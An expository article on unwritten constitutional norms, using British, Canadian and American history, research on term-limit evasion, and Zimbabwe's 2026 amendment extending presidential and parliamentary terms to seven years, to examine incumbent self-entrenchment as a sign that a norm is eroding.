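# Incumbent self-entrenchment as a sign that a constitutional norm is being eroded

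## What are constitutional norms, and how do they change?

Constitutional norms are unwritten rules that public officials treat as binding even though no court enforces them. Lawyers in Britain and the Commonwealth call them conventions, and most writers use the two words interchangeably. Norms settle matters that the written law leaves open, such as when a defeated government must resign or how far a president may steer a criminal investigation. They change constantly. A change counts as evolution if it preserves or improves democratic competition and the accountability of officials. It counts as erosion if officials come to feel less bound by the norm and competition or accountability suffers as a result. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because each party tends to see erosion in whatever its opponents do. One possible sign of erosion is self-entrenchment, in which incumbents (the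 people or party now holding office) change rules or institutions in ways that make them harder to remove or their choices harder to reverse.

Much of government depends on norms. Eugene Forsey, in *The Courts and The Conventions of The Constitution*, pointed out that a foreigner who read only Canada's constitutional law would think the country was a despotism. The law gives enormous powers to the Crown and its representatives and barely mentions the prime minister. By convention, ministers who answer to an elected House of Commons exercise those powers. If a government lost a vote of confidence there and then refused either to resign or to ask for an election, it would break no law and no judge could remove it, so it would face only political consequences.

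The Supreme Court of Canada also distinguished law from convention in *Constitutional Amendment References 1981* (1981). The federal government wanted to ask the British Parliament to amend the Canadian constitution over the objections of eight of the ten provinces. Seven of the nine judges held that the law did not require the provinces' agreement, but six held that a convention did. The plan was therefore lawful, but it breached the constitution in the wider sense that includes conventions.

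Norms also differ from habits. Chafetz and Pozen (2018), in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, use the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which a pattern of behavior is a norm in a group if most members conform to it, most expect others to approve of conformity or disapprove of its absence, and that expectation helps to make them conform. If every prime minister for a century had happened to attend one of three schools, that would be a habit, since nobody would accuse the next one of breaking a rule for going elsewhere.

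### Jennings's test and the prime minister's seat

Sir Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, proposed three questions for deciding whether a convention exists: what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. The Canadian judges adopted this test in 1981. In passages that Forsey quotes, Jennings wrote that one precedent with a good reason behind it may be enough, but that even a long string of precedents does not establish a convention unless the people concerned felt an obligation.

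A historian with good archives could answer the questions about precedent and belief, but answering the question about reasons requires a judgment about what the constitution is for. Ahmed (2022) argues in *A Theory of Constitutional Norms* that norms turn abstract principles, such as the separation of powers, into particular practices, much as table manners turn politeness into conduct. Other practices might have served the same principle, so people who read the principle differently will disagree about whether there is a good reason for the practice. Deciding whether a norm exists therefore involves a value judgment, even before anyone asks whether the norm is eroding. Lawyers have not found a purely factual test for the existence of a norm, and a purely factual test for erosion would have to do even more.

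A British prime minister must sit in the House of Commons, not the unelected House of Lords. The adoption of this rule shows how the test applies to a change that few people would now call harmful. By Forsey's count, Britain had eleven prime ministers between 1832 and 1902. Six of them governed from the Lords throughout their time in office, and a peer was prime minister for 14 of the last 16 years of that period. Anyone who asked Jennings's questions in 1902, when Lord Salisbury left office, would have found that the precedents contradicted the rule and that nobody felt bound by it.

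When the office of prime minister fell vacant in 1923, Lord Curzon confidently expected to get it. The King passed him over and explained that the prime minister had to be in the Commons now that Labour was the second-largest party. This set one precedent, and there was a strong reason for it, since the head of the government should face the main opposition in the elected chamber. It took longer for the politicians involved to believe that the rule bound them. When Neville Chamberlain resigned in 1940, the King would have liked to appoint Lord Halifax, with his peerage somehow suspended, and apparently no one involved, including Halifax, saw a seat in the Lords as an obstacle. Forsey takes the King's odd proviso as a sign that he, at least, recognized the rule, and adds that Labour would never have accepted Halifax anyway. By 1963 the rule was no longer in doubt, and Lord Home used the new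 Peerage Act to renounce his earldom and sought a seat in the Commons so that he could lead the government from there.

The norm that a prime minister should sit in the Commons developed gradually. The answers to all three of Jennings's questions changed over some sixty years, and no Act of Parliament ever laid down the rule. Canada developed the same norm. Two senators became prime minister in the 1890s without any constitutional objection, but when the Conservatives chose Senator Arthur Meighen as leader in 1941, he promptly resigned from the Senate to run for the Commons. In both countries, the new rule limited who could be chosen as prime minister and required the prime minister to face elected members.

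### Violation, reinterpretation, replacement, codification

Unlike a statute, which a legislature repeals on a known date by a known procedure, a constitutional norm has no agreed rules for changing it and usually no institution with authority to say what it now requires, as Tamir (2021) explains in *Constitutional Norm Entrepreneuring*. Tamir thinks norms rarely collapse at the first breach, though some scholars have concluded that they burst like soap bubbles. People are slow to revise their beliefs about what others will tolerate, and a norm that seems to collapse in a day has often been decaying for years.

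Open violation is the easiest kind of norm change to recognize. American presidents had observed a two-term limit since George Washington's time, until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and then a fourth. Chafetz and Pozen call this kind of change "destruction". They note that writers on the subject often use this one example, which suggests that clear cases are scarce.

Gradual reinterpretation, which they call "decomposition", is far more common. Officials still profess the norm but stretch what counts as complying with it. The filibuster, which lets a minority in the United States Senate block a vote, was a last resort for most of the chamber's history. By the early twenty-first century, senators of both parties routinely used or threatened it, while both parties kept denouncing its "excessive" use. Officials may also reinterpret whom a norm binds. A norm against White House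 interference in criminal investigations restrains less if fewer officials count as "the White House". Or the change may be in which excuses people accept. President Obama became more willing to act without Congress on the theory that unprecedented Republican obstruction justified it.

Reinterpretation can tighten a norm as well as loosen it. British governments long had the power to go to war without asking Parliament. Members of Parliament obtained a debate on Iraq in 2002 and a vote in 2003. The government granted the vote because it controlled a disciplined majority and did not expect to lose. The practice outlasted that government. In 2013 David Cameron's government lost a vote on military action in Syria, and Cameron announced that he would respect the result. Tamir calls this process "layering", since each step added a new expectation on top of the old power without abolishing it.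 The same incremental method that weakened the restraint on filibusters thus produced a new restraint on the executive, though how far it now reaches is disputed.

In other cases a new norm replaces an old one, as happened with the prime minister's seat. Lawmakers or other officials may also codify a norm, usually after someone has broken it or seems about to. Roosevelt's four victories led to the Twenty-Second Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. In the early 1970s, during President Nixon's conflicts with the press, the Justice Department put its practice of limiting subpoenas of journalists into written guidelines.

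Real episodes mix these forms. Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt had both sought third terms before Franklin Roosevelt, in circumstances unusual enough to make it unclear what the two-term norm forbade. Tamir describes another reading of the 1940 violation, in which Franklin Roosevelt may have established an exception for grave emergencies, with a world war under way, so that the norm survived in a qualified form until the Twenty-Second Amendment removed the exception. The facts are the same on both readings, because whether a norm was broken or adjusted depends on how broadly one states it, and partisans will state it in the way that suits them.

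### Why quiet change can be worse

Chafetz and Pozen argue that, for someone who values a norm, quiet reinterpretation is often a greater danger than open defiance, even though the end result may be the same. An official who flouts a norm attracts notice and has to give opponents reasons. Publicity brings resistance, from press criticism and street protest to action by courts or legislators, who may write the norm into law. An official who reinterprets a norm claims to be following it, so opponents have no obvious moment to object, and sanctions that depend on publicity never start.

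They seriously qualify this argument. If defenders of norms accepted it and stopped resisting open violations, the violations would become more dangerous. An official may also do both at once, or may get away with open defiance, which is more likely where voters are polarized and rely on separate sources of news. Above all, the argument depends on working elections, a strong press and civil society, and power spread across several institutions.

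Chafetz and Pozen judged in 2018 that these conditions held in the United States, and that President Trump's flagrant norm-breaking might therefore matter less than slower decay elsewhere in government. The mechanism they describe is plausible, but their judgment about the United States was a forecast. They made it before the mob attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, which Postema (2022), in *Constitutional Norms*, treats as grounds for deep concern. The argument is safest as a warning against using public outrage to measure how serious norm erosion is, since people may fight loudly over a trivial norm while an important one fades without controversy.

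Postema sorts departures from norms by the violator's attitude. An infringer departs from a norm without challenging it. A norm entrepreneur, or reformer, rejects the norm openly and hopes to improve or replace it. A saboteur wants to destroy the norm, or the constitutional system to which it belongs. In a review of the article for the online law journal Jotwell, Gilberto Morbach adds that the infringer typically appeals to some other norm as more important, and that the saboteur may game a norm instead of breaking it. Morbach also draws out the article's underlying idea that a norm survives only while violators and critics accept that they may call each other to account.

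The distinction between infringers, reformers and saboteurs takes account of intention, which a record of breaches leaves out, but intention is hard to judge from outside. Roosevelt in 1940 could be seen as an infringer who put the national emergency first or as a reformer who thought the two-term rule was a bad one, and his enemies attributed worse motives to him. Saboteurs also have good reason to present themselves as reformers. A test that people on different sides could share therefore needs to rest mainly on features of the change that they can observe.

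### Why breaking precedent proves little

A change in political practice can be unprecedented without eroding a constitutional norm. Lack of precedent is easy to observe and is the most common objection to such changes, but it would also have counted against many practices that are now accepted. Until 1868, a British government that lost a general election stayed in office until the new House of Commons met and voted it out. Leaving earlier would have looked almost like contempt of Parliament. Benjamin Disraeli resigned immediately after clearly losing that year's election, and William Gladstone reluctantly did the same in 1874. By 1981, the Supreme Court of Canada described prompt resignation after an opposition victory as a fundamental requirement of the constitution.

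Forsey explains that circumstances had changed. The Reform Act of 1867 had greatly enlarged the electorate, and voters who could not know the candidates personally chose between parties. Members no longer shifted between sides, so everyone knew the outcome before the House met. When an election produced no clear majority, as in 1885, 1892 and 1923, the old practice returned because the uncertainty that had justified it was back.

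Some norms develop where no earlier practice existed, but whenever one norm has replaced another, someone first had to break precedent. A rule against breaking precedent would have kept prime ministers in the House of Lords. It would also protect bad norms along with good ones. Chafetz and Pozen observe that American constitutional norms have at various times helped to entrench white supremacy and the subordination of women. They grant that stability has some value and that there are good reasons to worry when officials destroy a norm, but they argue that the age of a practice cannot determine whether it deserves to survive.

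The precedent test can also miss gradual erosion. Officials who reinterpret a norm step by step can cite a precedent for every step, so the test would pass the changes that Chafetz and Pozen find most worrying. Precedent is also disputed. Politicians describe their own conduct as consistent with past practice while their opponents call it unprecedented, and both can usually find support in a long enough history.

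What sets Disraeli's breach apart is its effect. He gave up power sooner than custom required, which is the reverse of self-entrenchment. Chafetz and Pozen likewise say that worry about a norm's destruction is most acute when narrow personal or partisan self-interest seems to be the motive. Considerations of this sort suggest four markers, meaning observable features of a change that count as evidence of erosion without proving it:

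- The change benefits the incumbents who make it, above all by making them harder to remove or their decisions harder to reverse.
- It weakens a check, that is, an institution such as an election, a court or a free press that can remove, overrule or expose those in power.
- The next government could not undo it by ordinary means.
- Rival parties, who would have to live under the new practice, do not support it.

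No court has adopted these four as a standard, and scholars have not agreed to treat them as one. They come from several literatures in law and political science with different purposes, and they can support different conclusions about the same case.

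## Why is a change that keeps its makers in power suspect?

Disraeli gave up power when he resigned as soon as he had lost the election of 1868, so his opponents had little to fear from the precedent. Incumbents who change the rules to stay in office attract suspicion even if they govern well, because democracies rely on elections to correct bad government. Nobody can list in advance all the mistakes a government might make, so the remedy has to be general. Voters can remove the government at the next election and choose another to reverse its decisions, whether the trouble was a bad tax, a lost war or a corrupt contract.

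Elections let voters correct a government's mistakes only if the people in office cannot block their own removal. Suppose a government doubles a tax and most voters hate it. They can vote the government out, and the next one can cut the tax. Now suppose the government postpones the election by five years. Most voters may hate that too, but during those years they cannot elect a new government to reverse the postponement or any other mistake the current one makes.

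This argument assumes only that officials who can lose office tend to behave better than those who cannot, not that voters are wise. Veritas gives one reason in *Can the Presidential Term-Limit be Extended?* (2025): politicians who know they will soon leave office are likely to moderate their conduct to avoid retribution, and to treat opponents with respect because those opponents may soon hold power. If so, entrenchment does damage well before any election that the incumbents would have lost.

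Incumbents who rewrite the rules for their own removal also have a conflict of interest. A president who asks for a longer term may sincerely believe that the country needs continuity, and may even be right. But a president who merely wanted to keep the job would say the same thing, so outsiders learn little from the claim. Voters can usually give officials the benefit of the doubt and judge the results at the next election, but this kind of change delays or weakens that judgment.

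### Closed channels and locked-up markets

The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely built a theory of the courts on this reasoning in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). Ely thought that unelected judges should usually leave policy to elected officials, whom voters can replace. Judges should step in when the political process itself breaks down, as when those in power close the channels of political change to keep their opponents out. Elected officials are the last people anyone should trust to diagnose this problem, since they benefit from it. On Ely's account, a judge who strikes down an unfair voting restriction returns the choice of policy to the voters rather than making it for them. Judges can therefore be suspicious of a law without taking a view on the merits of the party it helps.

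Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes, in *Politics as Markets* (1998), shifted the emphasis from the rights of individual voters to competition between parties. They compared politics to a market in which dominant firms try to lock out rivals. Holders of power, they wrote, try to keep it "by capturing the basic structures and ground rules of politics itself" (quoted in Levinson and Sachs, *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, 2015). One of their cases is Texas under segregation, where a conservative white elite controlled the Democratic Party by keeping black citizens from voting, and controlled the state through the party. Laws that make it hard for small parties to get on the ballot have a similar but milder effect, and the two large parties can agree on them.

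Competition law distinguishes success from abuse, so it does not punish a firm for selling the most popular product. In *The Rotation of Power in Constitutional Democracies*, Kouroutakis applies the same distinction to parties, arguing that wide and lasting support is legitimate but that using dominance to shut out future competition is a constitutional problem. A party can therefore win five elections in a row without entrenching itself, provided its rivals could have won any of them.

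But the ability of the whole body of citizens to remove the people in office is more important to protect than competition between parties, and regular changes of party are only a rough sign of that ability. Levinson and Sachs imagine a Republican majority in Ohio that makes wealth a condition of voting. Democrats lose badly at first, then adjust their program to suit the richer electorate, and after some years the two parties compete on even terms again. Poor people still have no vote. Ely's focus on voters therefore handles this case better than a focus on party competition.

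### The objection that all politics entrenches

Levinson and Sachs also raise a much larger difficulty. They distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules of elections, lawmaking and constitutional amendment, from functional entrenchment, which works through policies that strengthen allies or weaken opponents. Courts and legal scholars worry about the formal kind and mostly ignore the functional kind, although either can keep the same people in power.

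Their leading example is Wisconsin. American labor unions mostly support Democrats, with both money and volunteers. In 2011 a Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, and the Republican leader of the state senate said that without union money President Obama would find it harder to win reelection. The law exempted police and fire unions, including those that had endorsed the Republican governor. It did not take away anyone's vote or change any district boundaries. Some people defended the law on its merits, and a federal appeals court upheld it, accepting that the state had reason to avoid strikes by police officers and firefighters.

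There are Democratic examples too. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security, the federal pension program, so that, as he put it, "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Retired people had not been a powerful constituency, but the program turned them into one that defends its benefits. From the late 1930s onward, conservative Southern Democrats used labor law to fend off union organizers who were trying to take control of the party from them.

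The list of changes that can help keep their makers in power is almost endless. Rules on campaign money can steer donations toward incumbents and away from challengers. Immigration policy affects who will be voting in ten years, and admitting a new state adds two senators whose party is often predictable. A coalition that wants to protect its climate policy could try to pass an unrepealable statute, which courts would refuse to enforce. It could also set up a market in emissions permits, so that the firms holding permits would lobby to keep the system. Levinson and Sachs regard these methods as close substitutes. They ask, in effect, why a redrawn district should be suspect and a labor law should not, if a change is suspect because it benefits its makers.

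They consider two answers: formal entrenchment does more harm, and it is easier to identify. They find neither fully persuasive, and by the end they doubt that "entrenchment" has clear boundaries.

Judicial appointments raise the objection in another form. In *Understanding the Constitutional Revolution* (2001), Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson (a different Levinson) used the term "partisan entrenchment" for how a party that wins enough elections can place like-minded justices on the Supreme Court, who then carry its view of the constitution forward for decades. According to Ringhand's *Partisan Entrenchment and 18-year SCOTUS Terms* (2022), they saw nothing inherently wrong with this, because the constitution gives appointments to an elected president and Senate, and the process keeps constitutional law roughly in line, over time, with what Americans believe. Balkin and Levinson objected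 to *Bush v. Gore*, the decision that settled the 2000 presidential election, because five justices helped to choose the president who would choose future justices.

Their analysis suggests looking at how a benefit arises. A president who fills a vacancy on the Court gains influence that will outlast the presidency, but does so by having won an election, and a rival who wins can do the same. Ringhand thinks the link between elections and the Court has since weakened, partly because presidents who lost the popular vote appointed several justices. That is a reasonable complaint about the Electoral College but weaker evidence of self-entrenchment, since those presidents won under a rule they had inherited.

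### Which benefits count as evidence

The objection is right about a crude version of the marker that flags every policy that helps its makers win. Politicians normally hope their policies will do that, so the test would flag nearly everything. Even a change to voting rules can both help its makers and improve democracy. After the Civil War, Republicans in Congress gave the vote to black men in the South, partly out of conviction and partly, as Levinson and Sachs note, to secure their party's dominance. When Southern Democrats regained control, they used force, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from almost all black citizens and many poor whites. Both parties acted in their own interest, but the Republicans enlarged the group of people who could vote them out, while the Democrats shrank it by excluding those most likely to vote against them.

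The fact that a change benefits incumbents therefore proves little without considering the kind of benefit and its size. A benefit is good evidence of erosion if incumbents would keep it even after most citizens wanted them gone. Cancelled elections, purged voter rolls and skewed districts all protect incumbents in this way, but a popular pension program mostly does not. Levinson and Sachs say that a policy is entrenched only if an organized group can save it after it loses majority support, not if it survives because voters still like it. A pension lobby may well be able to do that, but it would be protecting the pension, and voters could still replace the government.

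Labor law and campaign finance fall in between. Citizens keep their votes, but one side has less money to reach them. It makes sense to treat this kind of benefit as weaker evidence, and to give it more weight when a law singles out its makers' opponents in ways that its stated purpose does not explain. By that measure, the Wisconsin exemption deserves scrutiny, including fair consideration of the state's explanation about strikes.

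This leaves a sliding scale rather than the line Levinson and Sachs were looking for. A court has good reason to want a line because it must either uphold a law or strike it down. A sliding scale is enough for an observer judging how likely it is that a norm is being eroded, since self-entrenchment can shift that estimate by a little or a lot.

How much a change helps incumbents matters because every electoral system favors somebody. Moving the date of an election may keep a government in office for years, a much larger advantage than the forty votes the opposition might lose when a polling place moves. The relevant baseline for judging a change is the situation just before it. Levinson and Sachs show that an obstacle can look like entrenchment against one baseline and not against another. In their example, an unpopular incumbent is hard to beat but has gained nothing from a rule change,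 because she had to beat an equally protected predecessor to get the job.

### Questions to put to a particular change

The most basic question is who gains and who loses compared with the old rule. The answer should name people and offices rather than abstractions such as "stability". American disputes over voter identification show why the answer also needs evidence. Democrats accuse Republicans of demanding identity documents to keep Democratic voters away, and Republicans accuse Democrats of resisting the rules so that illegal ballots will count. Each accusation assumes a measurable effect on turnout or fraud, and if that effect is tiny, the marker provides little evidence about either party.

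It also helps to ask whether the makers would accept the rule if they were in opposition. Their record is better evidence than their assurances, because a government can always say that it would. They may have denounced the same practice when they were out of power, or they may defend it in a region they govern and oppose it in one they don't. A rule that a party defends both in government and in opposition is less likely to be a device for keeping power. The question works poorly for a party that never expects to be in opposition, though that expectation is itself informative.

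A third test concerns timing. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule described rules that make decision-makers uncertain whether they will gain or lose from a decision. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Legislators do know their place, but delaying a decision's effect can make them less certain how it will affect them. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the American constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. Members can still vote for a raise, but some will have left office before it takes effect.

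The same device works for terms of office, since a country that needs longer presidencies can introduce them starting with the next president. South Korea limits its presidents to a single five-year term, which many people there consider too short. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, found numerous proposals to change this, but none that would have let the sitting president serve longer. The president's wish to stay in office cannot explain a proposal in that form, though it can still be a bad idea.

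Delaying when a change takes effect is a better safeguard against individuals than against parties. A president leaves office, but the party may expect to hold it for another generation and will willingly vote for powers that its next leader will inherit. A delayed change may therefore still favor a dominant party. A change that takes effect immediately may also be innocent, since delay wastes time in an emergency.

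### Measuring the gain from an electoral map

How much a change helps its makers is usually hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the old rule. Electoral maps are an exception. Researchers can program a computer to draw thousands of maps that meet the legal requirements, such as equal populations and connected districts, without using any information about how people vote. They then use the votes from a past election to count the seats each party would have won under each map. If the map the legislature enacted gives its makers far more seats than almost all the simulated maps, neither chance nor geography is a likely explanation.

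In an invented example, a state has 12 districts and two parties, A and B, which each won half the vote at the last election. Party A controls the legislature and draws a new map. A computer then draws 10,000 neutral maps, with the following results.

| Seats for party A | Number of neutral maps |
|---|---|
| 4 | 600 |
| 5 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 3,900 |
| 7 | 2,300 |
| 8 | 570 |
| 9 | 30 |

Across the 10,000 neutral maps, party A wins an average of just under 6 seats. Suppose party A's map gives it 9, about 3 more than the average. Only 30 of the neutral maps, or 0.3 percent, give it 9 or more. A map that gave party A 7 seats would be less suspect, because about 2,900 neutral maps, or 29 percent, give it at least that many, so the extra seat could easily be an accident of where people live.

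A second calculation tests more directly whether voters can remove party A from power. The researchers can lower its vote by, say, four percentage points in every part of the state and count again. Suppose the typical neutral map now gives party A 4 seats, a clear loss, while the enacted map still gives it 7. Party A would then keep its majority with 46 percent of the vote. This is entrenchment in the plain sense, because the party stays in power after losing the vote, whereas an extra seat or two may not matter much to who governs.

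Unlike a comparison of a party's share of seats with its share of votes, simulation can account for where voters live. If one party's supporters are concentrated in cities, even a neutral map may waste many of their votes. Levinson and Sachs cite the suggestion that gerrymandering, the drawing of districts for political advantage, helped Republicans keep the House of Representatives in 2012 with 1.4 million fewer votes than Democrats. We can't tell from those figures alone how much of the gap came from the maps and how much from geography. Levinson and Sachs also cite the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who found that parties with full control of a state government gave themselves about six percent more seats, on average, than they would have won under a map drawn by their opponents. The gain over a neutral map was presumably smaller, since the opponents would have favored themselves.

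The results depend on the program's settings. Someone has to decide how compact the districts should be, whether to keep counties whole and how to protect minority voters, and a partisan could choose settings that give the answer they want. Publishing the settings and repeating the exercise with different ones partly addresses this. The method does treat all mapmakers alike, so the same program can assess Republican districts in Texas and Democratic ones in California. No comparable technique exists for a union law or a longer presidential term, because nobody can generate 10,000 neutral versions of either.

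### Leaders who outstay their limits

Term-limit evasion is any maneuver that keeps a leader in office beyond the limit that applied when he or she took office. No simulation is needed to show who benefits and by how much, because the beneficiary is a specific person and anyone can count the extra years.

Versteeg and colleagues made the first global survey of presidents' attempts to stay past their term limits that included failed attempts. They took every country that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000, except some very small or constitutionally complicated ones, and identified 234 final permitted terms that expired in 106 countries up to August 2018. They then read news reports and scholarship on each one to see whether the president had tried to stay. They counted formal steps, such as an amendment bill or a court case, but not jokes or passing remarks. In borderline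 cases they looked for concrete action by the president and for public unrest.

They found 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the outgoing president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

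Versteeg and colleagues say that at least a third of presidents tried to stay in office, but 60 attempts in 234 expiring terms is about 26 percent. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president, not the incumbent. They report that the share rises to about half when the strongest democracies are left out. On any of these figures, many presidents leave when they reach their limit, so an attempt to stay distinguishes some leaders from others.

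Every president in the survey used procedures that were at least arguably lawful, and 46 of the 60 attempts came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections. Checking only whether leaders followed the rules would therefore have caught very few of these attempts. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that halted an attempt, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Courts assisted in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Most of the failed attempts failed because of broad public resistance. Senegal's Constitutional Council has since blocked an attempt too, when it stopped President Macky Sall from delaying the election of February 2024.

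*Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report by Grothe and Vaughan for the American democracy organization Freedom House, gives a more recent count. As of July 2026, the current heads of state of at least 36 countries had changed term-limit rules, or benefited from such changes, to remain in power. El Salvador, which abolished its limits in 2025, is among the latest. More than 85 percent of the leaders who sought to extend their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries rated Partly Free. The count covers only presidential and semi-presidential systems, because prime ministers seldom face term limits and parliament can dismiss them.

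No Free country is on that list, which fits the idea that evasion signals erosion but does not prove that evasion causes it. Leaders can more easily remove a limit where courts, parliaments and the press are already weak. Neither count tracks countries over time to compare those where leaders stayed with similar ones where leaders left. The figures show that evasion is common, usually takes a legal form and mostly happens where checks are weak.

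Some people defend evading term limits as democratic, because a limit stops voters from keeping a leader they like. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a term limit as a commitment by which a political community restricts its own later choices. Defenders of evasion argue that this commitment shouldn't bind a community that has changed its mind. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let President Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 percent of voters approved the necessary amendment in 2015.

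Reasonable people oppose term limits, and the argument supports their view, but it is a weaker defense of removing a limit for the person now in power. Long-serving presidents can fill courts and agencies with loyal appointees and enjoy publicity that no challenger can match, so votes held while they are in office are a poor guide to what people would choose freely. A community that has changed its mind about term limits can also abolish them for future presidents only, so including the incumbent needs a separate justification.

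### Zimbabwe's seven-year terms

Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution includes a safeguard against this problem. It limits presidents to two five-year terms, and under section 328(7), an amendment extending the time a person may hold a public office does not apply to anyone who held that office before the amendment. Markus Böckenförde, in Verfassungsblog's *The No-Benefit-Rule's Struggle for Survival* (2026), calls this a "no-benefit rule" and reports that only Liberia and Zimbabwe have tried it in Africa. The rule puts Vermeule's idea of delay into a constitution. Parliament may lengthen presidential terms by a two-thirds vote in each house, but the sitting president cannot benefit. To remove this protection, the government must also win a referendum.

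President Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe came to power in 2017 and was due to leave in 2028. RFI's *Zimbabwe's Ruling Party Accused of Hollowing Out Parliamentary Oversight* (2026) quotes a 2018 television interview in which he promised to serve no more than two terms. In October 2025 the ruling party, ZANU-PF, resolved that he should stay until 2030. According to Daily Sabah's *Zimbabwe's Mnangagwa signs controversial law extending rule to 2030* (2026), the National Assembly passed the constitutional amendment in June 2026 by 216 votes to 42 and the Senate by 75 to 4. Mnangagwa signed it on July 7. It lengthens the terms of the president and Parliament from five years to seven and moves the next general election from 2028 to 2030. The government held no referendum. Instead, the amendment applies the longer term to the incumbent "notwithstanding" section 328(7).

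Mnangagwa and every member of Parliament, including those who voted on the change, gain two years in office, or 40 percent of a full term under the old rule. Fortune Daniel Molokele, a member who opposes the law, told RFI that nothing now stops Mnangagwa from seeking more years in 2029, again without an election. Citizens lose the chance to choose a president and a parliament in 2028. Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026) reports attacks on opponents of the proposal and arbitrary arrests, which make it harder to read silence as consent.

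The government's stated reason is continuity. The Parliament of Zimbabwe's *Constitution of Zimbabwe (Amendment) Bill (No. 3), 2026* says in its preamble that national development programs benefit from stable policies and that stability allows governments to complete them. That is a respectable argument for seven-year terms. It would apply just as well to terms beginning in 2028, and section 328(7) would have produced that result if the bill had left it alone. Supporters can reply that Mnangagwa set 2030 as the target date for his current reforms, but a successor from the same party could finish them, and almost any president could cite unfinished work.

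Supporters also say that the two-term limit still stands, because only the length of a term has changed. *Does extending Zimbabwe's parliamentary and presidential term cycle require a referendum*, an opinion article in the Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay, makes the legal argument for this. In the earlier *Mupungu* case, the Constitutional Court distinguished limits on the number of terms from other conditions of tenure, and the article treats the length of a term as one of those conditions. Veritas had already argued the opposite, because section 328(1) defines a term-limit provision to include any provision that restricts how long someone may stay in a public post. The text seems to favor Veritas, though the court's precedent may count for more in practice. The dispute hardly matters for the marker, because on either reading the people who passed the law postponed their own next election by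 two years.

The law also shows that the timing test is weak where one party dominates. Parliament, instead of the voters, will now choose the president. ZANU-PF has governed since independence in 1980 and holds an overwhelming majority in Parliament. CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) warns that such a parliament could keep renewing Mnangagwa's mandate without a popular vote. So the change could help the incumbent, even though it applies only to future contests and might therefore look less self-serving than the two extra years.

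The Constitutional Court may still enforce the no-benefit rule. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reported that the court reserved judgment in two challenges on November 18, 2026. One applicant argues that about ten provisions went into the bill without the required public notice. Another argues that section 328(7) bars the president and sitting legislators from benefiting. The court postponed two other challenges, from war veterans and an opposition party, to January 2027.

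## When does a change weaken elections or courts?

Zimbabwe's no-benefit rule will make little difference unless the Constitutional Court is free to rule against the president. Incumbents who want to stay in power therefore have a strong reason to weaken courts as well as elections. In *Autocratic Legalism*, the Princeton scholar Kim Lane Scheppele treats a sustained attack on the institutions that check an elected leader as the first sign that the leader is becoming an autocrat. But governments also reform courts and election rules for good reasons, and most such reforms leave democracy intact.

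### A minimum core of democracy

The constitutional lawyers Rosalind Dixon and David Landau propose to judge a change by its effect on what they call the democratic minimum core. They developed the idea in a book about leaders who borrow the forms of liberal democracy in order to undermine it. Dixon and Landau (2021), in *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, a reply to the book's critics, describe three parts of the core:

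- regular, free and fair elections that several parties contest;
- the political rights and freedoms that citizens need in order to take part;
- the institutional checks needed to protect those elections and rights, such as independent courts and electoral commissions.

The list deliberately leaves out much that liberals value, including equality and personal freedom outside politics. Poland and Russia, for example, passed laws against certain claims about the nation's past. Dixon and Landau regard these laws as illiberal but doubt they have yet done much damage to the core. Dixon and Landau (2021) explain in *The Importance of Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* that a short list gives a clearer yardstick and leaves countries room to experiment. It also holds leaders to a standard they claim to accept, since many who denounce liberalism still call themselves democrats.

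Dixon and Landau decide what belongs in the core by comparing countries. If almost all well-functioning democracies share a practice, its loss is serious, and if they differ widely, a change probably matters less. Some countries allow their presidents one term and others two, so permitting a second term would rarely count as an attack on the core. Virtually no well-functioning presidential democracy allows unlimited re-election, so abolishing term limits often would count as an attack. They think Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court probably left the core intact, because he was fighting the Court over legislation and not trying to undermine elections.

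A change can damage elections even when it appears to extend democratic rights. Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutions and Abusive Electoral Regulation*, give the example of Hungary, which after 2011 offered citizenship and the vote to people of Hungarian descent in neighboring countries while making voting harder for Hungarian citizens who had moved abroad. The new voters tended to support the government, while emigrants in the West tended to oppose it. Either rule might be defensible alone, but it is hard to think of a neutral reason for adopting both.

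Dixon and Landau's example from Myanmar is less clear. In 2020 the electoral commission cancelled voting in many areas, which kept at least 1.2 million people from voting and left 22 seats in parliament empty. Dixon and Landau present this as a misuse of the power to protect fair elections. But there was real fighting in Rakhine State, where the commission cancelled most of the voting. The charge would be much stronger with evidence that the commission had applied a looser safety standard in areas friendly to the government.

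### Tushnet's objection and the reply

Dixon and Landau mostly reserve "abuse" for changes whose makers intend to harm the core, although they also recognize a weaker sense that requires only harmful effects. They infer intent from what leaders said and did before and after the change, from departures from normal procedure, and from other changes made around the same time. In Nicaragua, for instance, the Supreme Court excluded opposition-appointed judges from the panel that considered presidential term limits.

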